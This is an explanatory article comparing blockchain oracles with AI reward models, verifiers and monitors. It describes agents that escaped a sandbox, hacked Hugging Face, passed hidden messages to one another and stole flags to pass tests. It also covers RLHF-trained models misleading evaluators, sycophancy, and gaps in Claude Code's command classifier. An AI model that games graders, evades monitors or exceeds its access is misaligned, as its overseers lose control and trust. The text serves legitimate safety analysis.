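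People still choose the statement that Lean checks, and they can choose the wrong one. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of trying to prove that every prime number above 2 is odd. The faithful version says that if *p* is prime and greater than 2, then *p* is odd. Another version says that if *p* is prime and *p* equals 4, then *p* is odd. Lean accepts a proof of this too, because no prime equals 4 and anything follows from an impossible assumption. The theorem has a reassuring name, `primes_are_odd`, and a valid proof, but it doesn't establish that any prime is odd.

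Such mistakes occur in practice. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, study the translation of ordinary mathematical language into Lean, and warn that a statement can pass Lean's checks while omitting an assumption or having no content. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* audited five widely used collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI systems. Automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, and a machine could certify the fault in 398 of them, for instance by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

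The kernel can fail as well. Ramana Kumar discovered a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. Lean (2026) released a fix on July 28, 2026. A separate checker, nanoda, had a different bug, since fixed, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A second checker therefore protects well against accidents but less well against someone who can study both programs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* predicts that AI agents will learn to exploit such flaws if their training rewards them for getting past a proof checker.

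A kernel bug is still a different kind of problem from a covered rain gauge. Anyone with enough skill can find the bug in the code, and the fix works for everyone. But even an expert can't tell from the message "112 millimeters" whether a tarpaulin was covering the gauge.

Formal proof thus removes the observation and makes the ruling mechanical, so only the standard still depends on trusted judgment. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents this as a way to extend human oversight of AI. A person needs to follow only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which are much shorter than the machine-written proof. This saves a lot of work, but less when the proof concerns a physical system. A proof that a braking program stops a car within 40 meters depends on an assumption about how well the tires grip the road, and somebody has to measure that.

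### Sensors and the people who install them

A rain gauge measures rainfall without relying on anyone's judgment. In one common design, a small bucket tips each time a fixed amount of water has collected, and a counter records the tips. If the contract reads the counter directly, the chain of checks ends with a device.

However, people chose the device and decided where to put it. They also calibrate it, typically by pouring in a measured volume of water and comparing the count. The technician relies on a measuring flask, whose maker relied on a more accurate reference, and the series ends at an agreed definition of the unit. A definition is about as good a stopping place as exists, since it makes no claim about the weather that could be wrong. But calibration checks the gauge only on the day of the test, so it can't reveal whether a tree has since grown over it.

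Here people judge the accuracy of the gauge rather than the summer's rainfall, which affects the risk of corruption. Mik's *Smart Contracts* (2022), a legal critique of the technology, points out that the incentive to compromise an oracle grows with the value of what it controls. A technician who calibrates a gauge in April doesn't know whether an error in August will benefit the farmer or the insurer, and may not know that the policy exists, whereas a token holder who votes on a disputed market knows who will profit. Sensors still depend on human judgment, but that judgment can be made when nobody has much reason to bribe the person making it.

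### Sources that support one another

Evidence is often a web of sources that can be checked against one another, rather than a chain that ends in a final one. Hope and Ludlow describe an oracle network for football scores in which one person attends the game, another watches the news and a third asks the league office. Each source can expose an error in the others. Nearby stations and a humidity reading exposed the suspicious temperature in Paris in much the same way.

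Such a web can be very reliable when its sources err independently, but less so when they share a point of failure. If each gauge has a 10% chance of wrongly indicating a drought, and the errors are independent, the chance that a majority of three gauges is wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With nine gauges, it is about 0.09%. But if there is also a 2% chance that the one company servicing all nine has set them to read low, the chance of a wrong verdict rises to about 2.1%. Adding a hundred more gauges serviced by the same company would not bring it below 2%.

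We can't tell from the gauges' agreement which of these situations holds, because nine accurate gauges would agree just as well as nine with the same fault. Someone has to know who services them. That knowledge can itself be checked, for example against company records or by visiting the sites, so it needn't be a final authority either. Even if the whole arrangement is circular, as the skeptics would say, it is much more reliable than two gauges calibrated against each other, because many separate things would have to go wrong together for it to mislead us.

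Webs also need a rule for when their sources disagree. Many oracle systems discount outliers, but *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (July 2025 draft) notes that an outlier isn't necessarily wrong. If a cloudburst hits one rain gauge and misses the other eight, the outlier is the accurate reading for that gauge's field.

The argument therefore shows that a scheme acts even though its evidence as a whole could fit more than one state of the world, but not that every scheme rests on a single trusted judgment.

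### An AI judge in place of a person

The claim that people rely on a human judgment is hardest to defend when an AI system makes the ruling. For example, the farmer and the insurer could agree to accept a language model's decision based on the gauge data, satellite images and photographs from neighbors, with no person judging the case.

Human judgment may still be present in the model's training. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues published by the UK's AI Security Institute, calls human judgments critical at every stage of making AI systems behave as people want. People select the data, state the preferences the model learns from, audit the finished system and oversee it at work. That describes current practice but doesn't show that every possible judge must depend on people in the same way.

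*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a training method that uses much less human judgment. The AI predicts something measurable, such as next month's rainfall, and a chance event E determines whether anyone will read the prediction. If E happens, the prediction stays hidden while an automated system waits for the month to end, compares the prediction with the outcome and gives the AI a reward R for accuracy. If E doesn't happen, the AI gets no reward and shuts down before people read its prediction. The reward is therefore R′ = I·R, where I is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. The AI can't increase its reward by manipulating readers, because the reward is zero whenever people read the prediction.

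Nobody rates the answers, but the method depends on an automated validator that nobody can manipulate. If the validator is a rain gauge that a farmer covers every July, an AI that predicts the gauge's readings will score higher than one that predicts the actual rainfall, because checking again stops at the gauge.

Deciding to use an AI judge is a human judgment, but so is deciding to use a bridge or an elevator. If that kind of decision is enough to make the premise true, then the premise is true of every machine, and we learn nothing specific about enforcement from it.

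Caldarelli makes a different objection in the same draft, writing that "trying to solve one black box with another is conceptually incoherent." This goes too far. Most people can't explain how a digital thermometer works, but they trust it because it has been right before. An AI judge can earn trust in the same way. If it decides 300 test disputes without an error, its true error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule. But this figure applies only to disputes like those in the test, and an attacker will look for a different kind. Somebody also had to supply the right answers for the test. Using a panel of several models helps less than it seems to because, as Caldarelli also observes, language models share many weaknesses and perhaps training data, and may all invent the same false answer.

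Even the answer key could eventually come from instruments or other AI systems, and another AI could choose which judge to use. The scheme would still rely on something unchecked, but the nearest human judgment might be years old and unrelated to the case. So the fifth premise describes how people build enforcement schemes today, but it isn't a logical necessity and could stop being true.

Every automated verdict about the outside world depends on something the scheme did not check, which may be a person, an instrument, a model or the independence of several sources. It does not have to be a person's judgment of the particular case. If the rule concerns only code or mathematics, the scheme may need no trusted observation, though people generally still have to decide whether it is the rule they wanted.

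### Why nobody can write out the whole standard

Better instruments improve observations, and better judges improve rulings. The standard is harder to fix. Philosophers of law and language have long doubted that anyone can write a rule carefully enough to answer every question in advance.

The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated the problem in 1958 with an imaginary rule banning vehicles from a park. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear cases surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. An ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates might or might not be. Hart thought judges have to use discretion in the penumbra because the rule's wording doesn't settle those cases. Schauer (2008) traces the debate that followed in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*.

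Lon Fuller, an American critic of Hart, replied that words alone don't settle even the clear cases. Suppose a group wants to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, yet banning it seems silly. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply the rule against vehicles without knowing what it is for.

Both problems occur in automated contracts. Hart's account fits the dispute over Zelensky's jacket well, because the jacket was in the penumbra of "suit." The crop policy is closer to Fuller's truck example. A reading of 112 millimeters is clearly below 120, but if the farm itself had plenty of rain, paying for a drought defeats the purpose of the insurance.

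Hart was criticizing the legal realists, a group of lawyers who in his view exaggerated how uncertain the law is because they concentrated on difficult appeals. Karl Llewellyn, one of the realists, had acknowledged the distortion and compared the place of lawsuits among disputes to that of "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" in normal life. Only about 0.2% of proposals on Polymarket are disputed, which suggests that most of its questions also fall in the core. But hard cases stay rare partly because most people aren't looking for them. Attackers look for them deliberately, and training moves a model toward them whenever they score well. Cases in the penumbra, though rare in court, could therefore make up much of what an optimizer finds.

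Hart later called this feature of rules "open texture," a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* discusses how both Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein influenced Hart. Open texture is more than ordinary vagueness, because a word that has no doubtful cases today can acquire one later. For example, "Sell any bitcoin by May 31" looked exact until a company sold some by that date but told no one until June.

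Adding definitions helps with the cases the drafters have thought of. But if they define a vehicle as a self-propelled machine with wheels, the park's ban will cover motorized wheelchairs, and they will need an exception, whose words will need explaining in turn. Wittgenstein made this point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with the example of a teacher who trains a pupil to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and sincerely believes this is going on in the same way. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both the teacher's rule and the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that." The teacher can offer an explanation, but the pupil can misunderstand that too.

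Wittgenstein thought that people usually agree on how to continue because they share training, habits and ways of correcting each other, and that at some point they simply act without consulting a further interpretation. He did not conclude that rules are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* explains that Hart used insights from Wittgenstein and J.L. Austin to address problems in legal philosophy. The example also applies to a developer who trains a model on ten thousand labeled answers, because many different rules fit all of this data but imply different labels for the next answer.

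Computer code can make a rule precise. A program that adds 2 will print 1002 after 1000 every time, and "less than 120 millimeters at station 417" has almost no borderline cases. This precision replaces uncertainty about what the words mean with basis risk, a gap between what the rule measures and what it is meant to achieve. Users may not notice the gap. Mik imagines a smart contract whose description promises a fixed monthly payment from one account to another, while its code also diverts 0.1% of each payment to an anonymous third account. The code is public, but most users can't read it, so they rely on the description.

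Economists reached a similar conclusion about contracts between people, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to the reward functions that developers use to train AI. Real contracts are always incomplete, meaning that they don't state what each party owes in every possible situation. The parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and some facts are impossible to prove to a court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge fill it when more is known. Developers who design rewards face most of the same limits, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

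The paper's main example, adapted from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. After training, a vase appears in its path. The reward doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around it, because the contract also has implied terms that come from law, custom and the prospect of being fired or feeling ashamed.

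A general instruction to disturb as little as possible wouldn't replace those terms. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, the vase hardly matters, unless the patients hold it sacred and believe that breaking it will make them worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust solution will need AI systems that can consult the norms of the society around them. Today's language models have made some progress toward this, and one asked to plan the job would very likely avoid the vase. But a scheme that relies on the model to supply the missing terms has to trust its judgment about what they should be.

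Contract theory also gives reasons not to measure something just because it is easy to measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to score. Economists have shown that a weaker incentive for the measurable task, or none, can produce better work overall. A more exact rule about one part of an AI system's job can therefore make its overall work worse.

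### Where the comparison with blockchains fails

The oracle problem is severe on a blockchain partly because nobody is in charge. At an AI company, an error in one verdict need not be final, because managers can correct a reward, retrain a model, restore a wrongly blocked account or withdraw a product. Many of them plan from the start to revise their rewards.

Blockchains are less rigid than this contrast suggests. In 2016 an attacker exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, and most of the Ethereum community then adopted a changed version of the ledger that returned the money. Developers have also found ways to make smart contracts modifiable, though Mik notes that this gives power to whoever may modify them, which users hoped to avoid. AI companies' verdicts, meanwhile, are not always reversible. If a filter lets through instructions for making a weapon, blocking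 the account afterward doesn't take the instructions back. Even when a verdict can be reversed, somebody has to notice the error first.

A larger difference is that training can lead an AI system to exploit an error without anyone intending it. Bribing a vote requires a briber who expects a profit, so oracle designers can protect a prediction market by asking whether corruption costs more than it pays. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall that OpenAI rewarded an AI system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle around a group of targets, collecting points without ever finishing the race. It had no stake to lose and no bribe to collect, so that calculation does not apply.

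Training also tries far more answers than human attackers usually do. If a scoring system overrates one answer in 100,000, a person who tries a few dozen will probably never find one. A training run that samples ten million answers will produce about a hundred of them, and each time the reward makes similar answers more likely.

A prediction market covers one question, and thousands of traders can spend days examining the evidence. A reward function has to assign a value to anything the AI might do, including things nobody has thought of. People can judge only a small sample of outputs, so nearly all the rest are scored by a model that generalizes from those judgments. Blockchain oracles have no real equivalent, which would require token holders to rule on a few thousand markets and a program to infer the results of all the others.

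An AI judge that gives slightly different answers to the same question could split a blockchain's ledger, just as conflicting rainfall figures could. An AI company can avoid this problem by running a single copy of its judge on its own servers, where no other computer has to agree.

### Who has compared them before

The existing comparisons are few, and most address a different question. Caldarelli asks whether AI can solve the oracle problem, which is nearly the reverse of asking what we can learn about AI from the oracle problem, and concludes that AI "does not remove the need for trust; it redistributes it." Caldarelli's draft does connect the two subjects in its conclusion, where it applies a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener to both. Wiener wrote that people who hand a task to a machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it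 is the one they really want.

Chainlink's *Why AI Needs Blockchain Oracles for Secure Automation* likens AI models to blockchains because both are isolated from outside data, and it promotes the company's oracles as a source of verified data for AI. It covers the data a model receives, whereas enforcement involves judging the model's output.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield come closest in substance, since they match the reasons contracts are incomplete with the reasons rewards go wrong. They consider ordinary contracts, where courts and customs fill the gaps. Mik describes what happens when code carries out an agreement using facts from an oracle. The two papers supply most of the comparison between AI enforcement and blockchain oracles. However, both argue from concepts and existing cases, and neither tests whether designs that fail on a blockchain also fail in AI training.

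## Reward models and verifiers in training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers pay annotators to compare answers and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then train the chatbot, called the policy, to score well with the reward model. Much like a voting oracle in a prediction market, the reward model turns many people's judgments into a number, and software acts on that number without checking whether the judgments were right.

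### From written guidelines to a reward

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to summarize leases for tenants. It writes guidelines telling annotators to prefer the more accurate and useful summary. These guidelines are the standard, but they leave many questions unanswered, such as whether a useful summary should be short or complete.

An annotator receives a twenty-page lease and two summaries. Summary A mentions a penalty for moving out early. Summary B reads more smoothly but omits the penalty. The guidelines require the annotator to check which summary matches the lease, which means reading the lease. Someone with three minutes will probably read the summaries and skim the lease. The annotator picks B, and that judgment enters the dataset as "B preferred." The record doesn't show whether the annotator reached the page with the penalty.

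To turn thousands of clicks into scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The reward model is a language model that developers have altered to output a single number, the summary's score. A formula converts the difference between two summaries' scores into the probability that an annotator chose the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. If the model scores summary A at 1.2 and summary B at 0.7, the formula gives a 62% chance that the annotator chose A. The annotator chose B, so training adjusts the model to lower A's score relative to B's. After many corrections like this, the model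 can score summaries that no annotator has seen.

The formula also resolves disagreements among annotators. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer short summaries and 40% want every clause included. Because the formula uses a single scale for everybody, it treats the minority's choices as noise around a common taste and scores short summaries about 0.4 higher. A chatbot trained to maximize the score will then write short summaries for all its users, although nobody decided that the minority's preference should always be overridden. The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to all of them changes no prediction, so a high score shows only that an answer beats other answers, which may all be bad.

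In the last step, the policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model now supplies both the observation and the ruling. If its developers don't include the lease in its input, it will still score each summary, but it can't detect when a summary omits a penalty stated in the lease.

### How often annotators agree

Annotators disagree even about questions with definite answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave engineering and computer science students ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The correlation between different students' verdicts was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

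More recent figures are not much better. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. They agreed more about law and regulation than about the arts. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% agreement on legal answers in a check of 5% of its pairs, with annotators following a detailed rubric. A rubric can raise agreement by narrowing the standard, but people who apply it in the same way will also repeat any mistake in it.

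People don't always make the same judgment twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many slight preferences are close to random.

The study of research reports treats the 71.4% agreement between its experts as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their choices, which is a little low. If four out of five experts would prefer report A, two random experts agree 68% of the time, while a model that always picks A agrees with 80% of them. A reward model can therefore predict an expert's choice better than another expert can, because it averages out individual lapses, though not mistakes that most of the experts make.

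### How selection favors errors

A reward model that is right on average can still badly misjudge the answers it ranks highest. Suppose the chatbot writes 100 summaries and keeps the one with the best score, a method called best-of-n sampling. Their true quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's error has the same distribution and is independent of quality. Each score is the sum of quality and error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

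The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning score is about 3.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of a high score on average, and the winner's true quality is about 1.8. With a perfect scorer, the winner's quality would be about 2.5.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, with independent normal errors, the share of a high score that reflects true quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of quality plus the variance of error. If the errors had four times the variance of quality, a fifth of the winning score would reflect true quality.

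In this simple case, selecting from more summaries still yields a better one. The highest-scoring of 10,000 summaries would have a score of about 5.4 but a true quality of only about 2.7.

Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, can make the results worse. As a crude example, suppose one summary in a thousand contains a phrase that adds 20 points to its score regardless of quality. About ten of the 10,000 summaries contain the phrase, and one of those ten gets the highest score. Its true quality averages about 1.1, so the developer would usually have done better by generating only 100 summaries.

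Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model it started from, even if training penalizes it for moving away from that model. When the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets true quality keep rising. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

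Hiring more annotators does little to correct errors they all share. Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 summaries. With one annotator, the chosen summary has a true quality of about 1.8. Averaging the scores of ten annotators raises this to about 2.4 if their errors are independent. If half the variance of their errors comes from a common weakness, such as trusting a confident tone, ten annotators raise it only to about 2.0, and a million would barely improve on that.

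### How far a policy can safely be trained

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization, the problem that arises when a policy trains too hard against an imperfect reward model. Paying people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimized answers against the small models and scored them with the large one. As optimization continued, the large model's scores rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising.

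They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, the true reward R followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

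Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly errors reduce that improvement. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The researchers chose that formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping training early, though other settings might give a different result.

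Independent normal errors can't produce the decline, because with such errors, true quality always rises with the score. If Kwa and colleagues are right that reward models' errors are light-tailed, the decline more likely occurs because the errors depend on the answer. For example, a reward model may overrate a certain style, and the policy can learn to produce that style every time.

These experiments used another reward model's scores as the measure of "true" quality. The curves therefore show how a model trained to imitate that reward model diverges from it under optimization, but they don't measure any errors the original model learned from its annotators.

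Later work found the same pattern in some newer methods that train the policy directly on annotators' choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

Reward optimization improves slowly as developers collect more comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If the data is the limiting factor, doubling the improvement requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The pattern held in experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, even when random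 noise reversed about a third of the labels. The paper concludes that developers should let K grow only about as fast as log M, since training beyond that risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

### Training that works on the judges

When a policy exploits flaws that only the reward model has, people can recognize the resulting answers as bad. Exploiting weaknesses that the reward model learned from people is more worrying, because the people who check the policy's work will be fooled too.

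Wen and colleagues tested for this with two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the models with RLHF, then asked paid evaluators to judge 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The evaluators earned more when they were right. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it had a large effect on the evaluators:

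| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general human preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

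In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On programming tasks, they wrote less readable code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

A later review of the code, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. It found that the reward models for the reading task saw only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story. The policy saw only a short extract of the story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to work out the answer. When the reviewers gave both the full story, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

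The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information reflected how human judges had worked in earlier research, but the paper didn't mention this. They reran only one of the two reading setups and did not repeat the human study. They found less severe cuts in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were incomplete.

The original reading experiment is a poor guide to normal RLHF, but it resembles the lease example. A reward model without access to the lease or the story can't check accuracy, so it can reward little besides persuasive argument. Even so, when the reviewers restored the missing-information problem but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't get worse.

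Firmer evidence comes from ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using when OpenAI updated its main model, GPT-4o, in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this reward combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

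OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But a thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, not whether it was good for them. Someone rating a flattering answer also has a stake in the verdict, much like a token holder with a bet.

People had another chance to catch the problem before the release. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The testers knew the standard and had made a relevant observation, but OpenAI went with the users' response and released the model, which it later called "the wrong call." More user ratings wouldn't have helped, since users shared the weakness. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the withdrawal, adds that with 500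 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference." Putting all annotators on one Bradley-Terry scale has the same limit.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes using evaluators' mistakes instead of just trying to prevent them. Its example is a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong movement. If the developer knew what an evaluator believed, they could count the approval in favor of grasping instead of hovering.

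In their model, an evaluator's feedback is the sum of the features the evaluator believes are present, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values it. Suppose the evaluator gives the video 1 point, believing that it shows a grasp and nothing else of value. The developer infers that a grasp is worth 1 point. The hand hovered without grasping anything, so its movement earns 0, whereas ordinary training would have given it 1 point.

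The method needs enough variety in the evaluator's beliefs. If the evaluator thinks that grasps and gentle movements always occur together in the videos, the feedback reveals only their combined value. The developer must also know what the evaluator believed, and Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could help to estimate this. That would shift trust from the evaluator's judgment of the robot to an AI model's estimate of the evaluator's beliefs. The proposal is theoretical, without experiments.

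### Tests and answer keys

For some tasks, developers can replace the annotator with a verifier, a program that marks each output right or wrong. It might check the final answer to a math problem against an answer key or run tests on a piece of code. In the math case, a persuasive argument for a wrong answer doesn't change the mark, because the verifier checks only the final answer.

A verifier's standard still comes from the people who wrote its answer key or tests. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues used a simple verifier that gave the policy a reward of 1 if its program passed two easy tests. They chose it to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The policy learned to write programs that passed these tests but failed some of the full set, which averaged 34 per problem. This gap between passing the tests and being correct is a form of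 basis risk. A larger set of tests reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a program could pass every test in the full set and still fail on an input that none of them covers.

Answer keys can also come from a vote. For the reading task, the key came from three to five people who had read the stories without a time limit. They were probably right far more often than someone with three minutes, but a policy that disagreed with them would lose its reward even when they were wrong. The verifier has no procedure for resolving such a dispute, so its first verdict stands unless a developer notices the mistake.

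A verifier also depends on whoever keeps the answers away from the policy. A matching answer is good evidence that the policy solved the problem only if the policy had no easier way to get it.

### The stolen answers at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires an AI agent to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on isolated virtual computers to contain them.

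The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and reported that they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes how agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages, shared what they discovered and divided up the work.

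Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way to give up among the causes.

OpenAI found that an earlier training run, which contributed to the main model involved, had reinforced similar behavior. Agents in that run increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code. One agent that had to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

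A flag is the same string of characters whether an agent earns it honestly or steals it, so a grader that receives only the flag can't tell the difference. If developers use such a grader in training, they reward theft as much as skill, and when the agent can't solve a task, stealing the flag is the only way it can get the reward.

The crop contract had no record of the tarpaulin, but OpenAI had records of what its agents did. The standard for judging those actions was also clear, but neither the standard nor the records reached the grader. Some agents had written down the problem, including one that called attacking Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized," and others refused to take part. A language model shown these records and asked whether breaking into another company was an acceptable way to pass a test would very likely have answered no. When OpenAI later ran its automated review system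 on some of the records, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

This makes the failure easier to fix than the dispute over Zelensky's jacket, where people had all the evidence but disagreed about the standard. OpenAI is now making more use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping safely or reporting that the task is broken. Such graders should catch obvious theft. But they have to judge the agent's conduct, whereas the old grader only compared two strings, so agents can learn to exploit the graders' errors too. Penalizing suspicious reasoning may also just teach an agent not to write it down.

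Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the events of July 7 to 13. The training runs began in May and June, so the explanation of how the models learned to cheat comes mainly from OpenAI's own investigation.

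According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the correct flag and could have stopped. But they had read in a public description of ExploitGym that the grader also checks whether an agent used the intended weakness. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face, some for days, to satisfy that second check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include it, so the extra attacks could not have raised their scores.

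## AI monitors and the people who read their alarms

OpenAI ran its review system on the Hugging Face records only after the event. A monitor checks such records while an agent works, or soon afterward, so that someone can step in.

Most monitors are part of a process that ends with human review. Software records what the agent did and sometimes the reasoning it wrote down. A model reads the record and scores how suspicious it looks. If the score passes a threshold, the session joins a queue, where a reviewer reads it and decides whether to dismiss the alarm, stop the agent or suspend the user's account. The reviewer can judge only what the software recorded, and normally reads only the sessions that scored above the threshold, so they may never find out about an error at an earlier step.

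### What the monitor receives

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user to approve commands before it ran them. In a newer setting called auto mode, a classifier monitors the commands instead and can block one before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches," which are separate lines of work on a project's code. The agent picked out branches on a shared server by their names and issued a command to delete them. The classifier should block this command because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

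The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations because an agent could write a persuasive one, such as a claim that the user had already approved a deletion. In tests, the classifier did worse when it also received the explanations and results. But without the earlier results, it can't check whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that ID or invented it.

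Some actions never reach the classifier, including reading files and editing files inside the project. Anthropic trusts that these actions do little harm and that users can find bad edits in the project's version history.

Developers also have to trust the labels that mark their test examples as dangerous or safe. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. But actions that nobody noticed couldn't enter this collection, and they may be the hardest to detect, so the true miss rate could be higher.

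In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR," meaning a proposed change to the code, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's recorded history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

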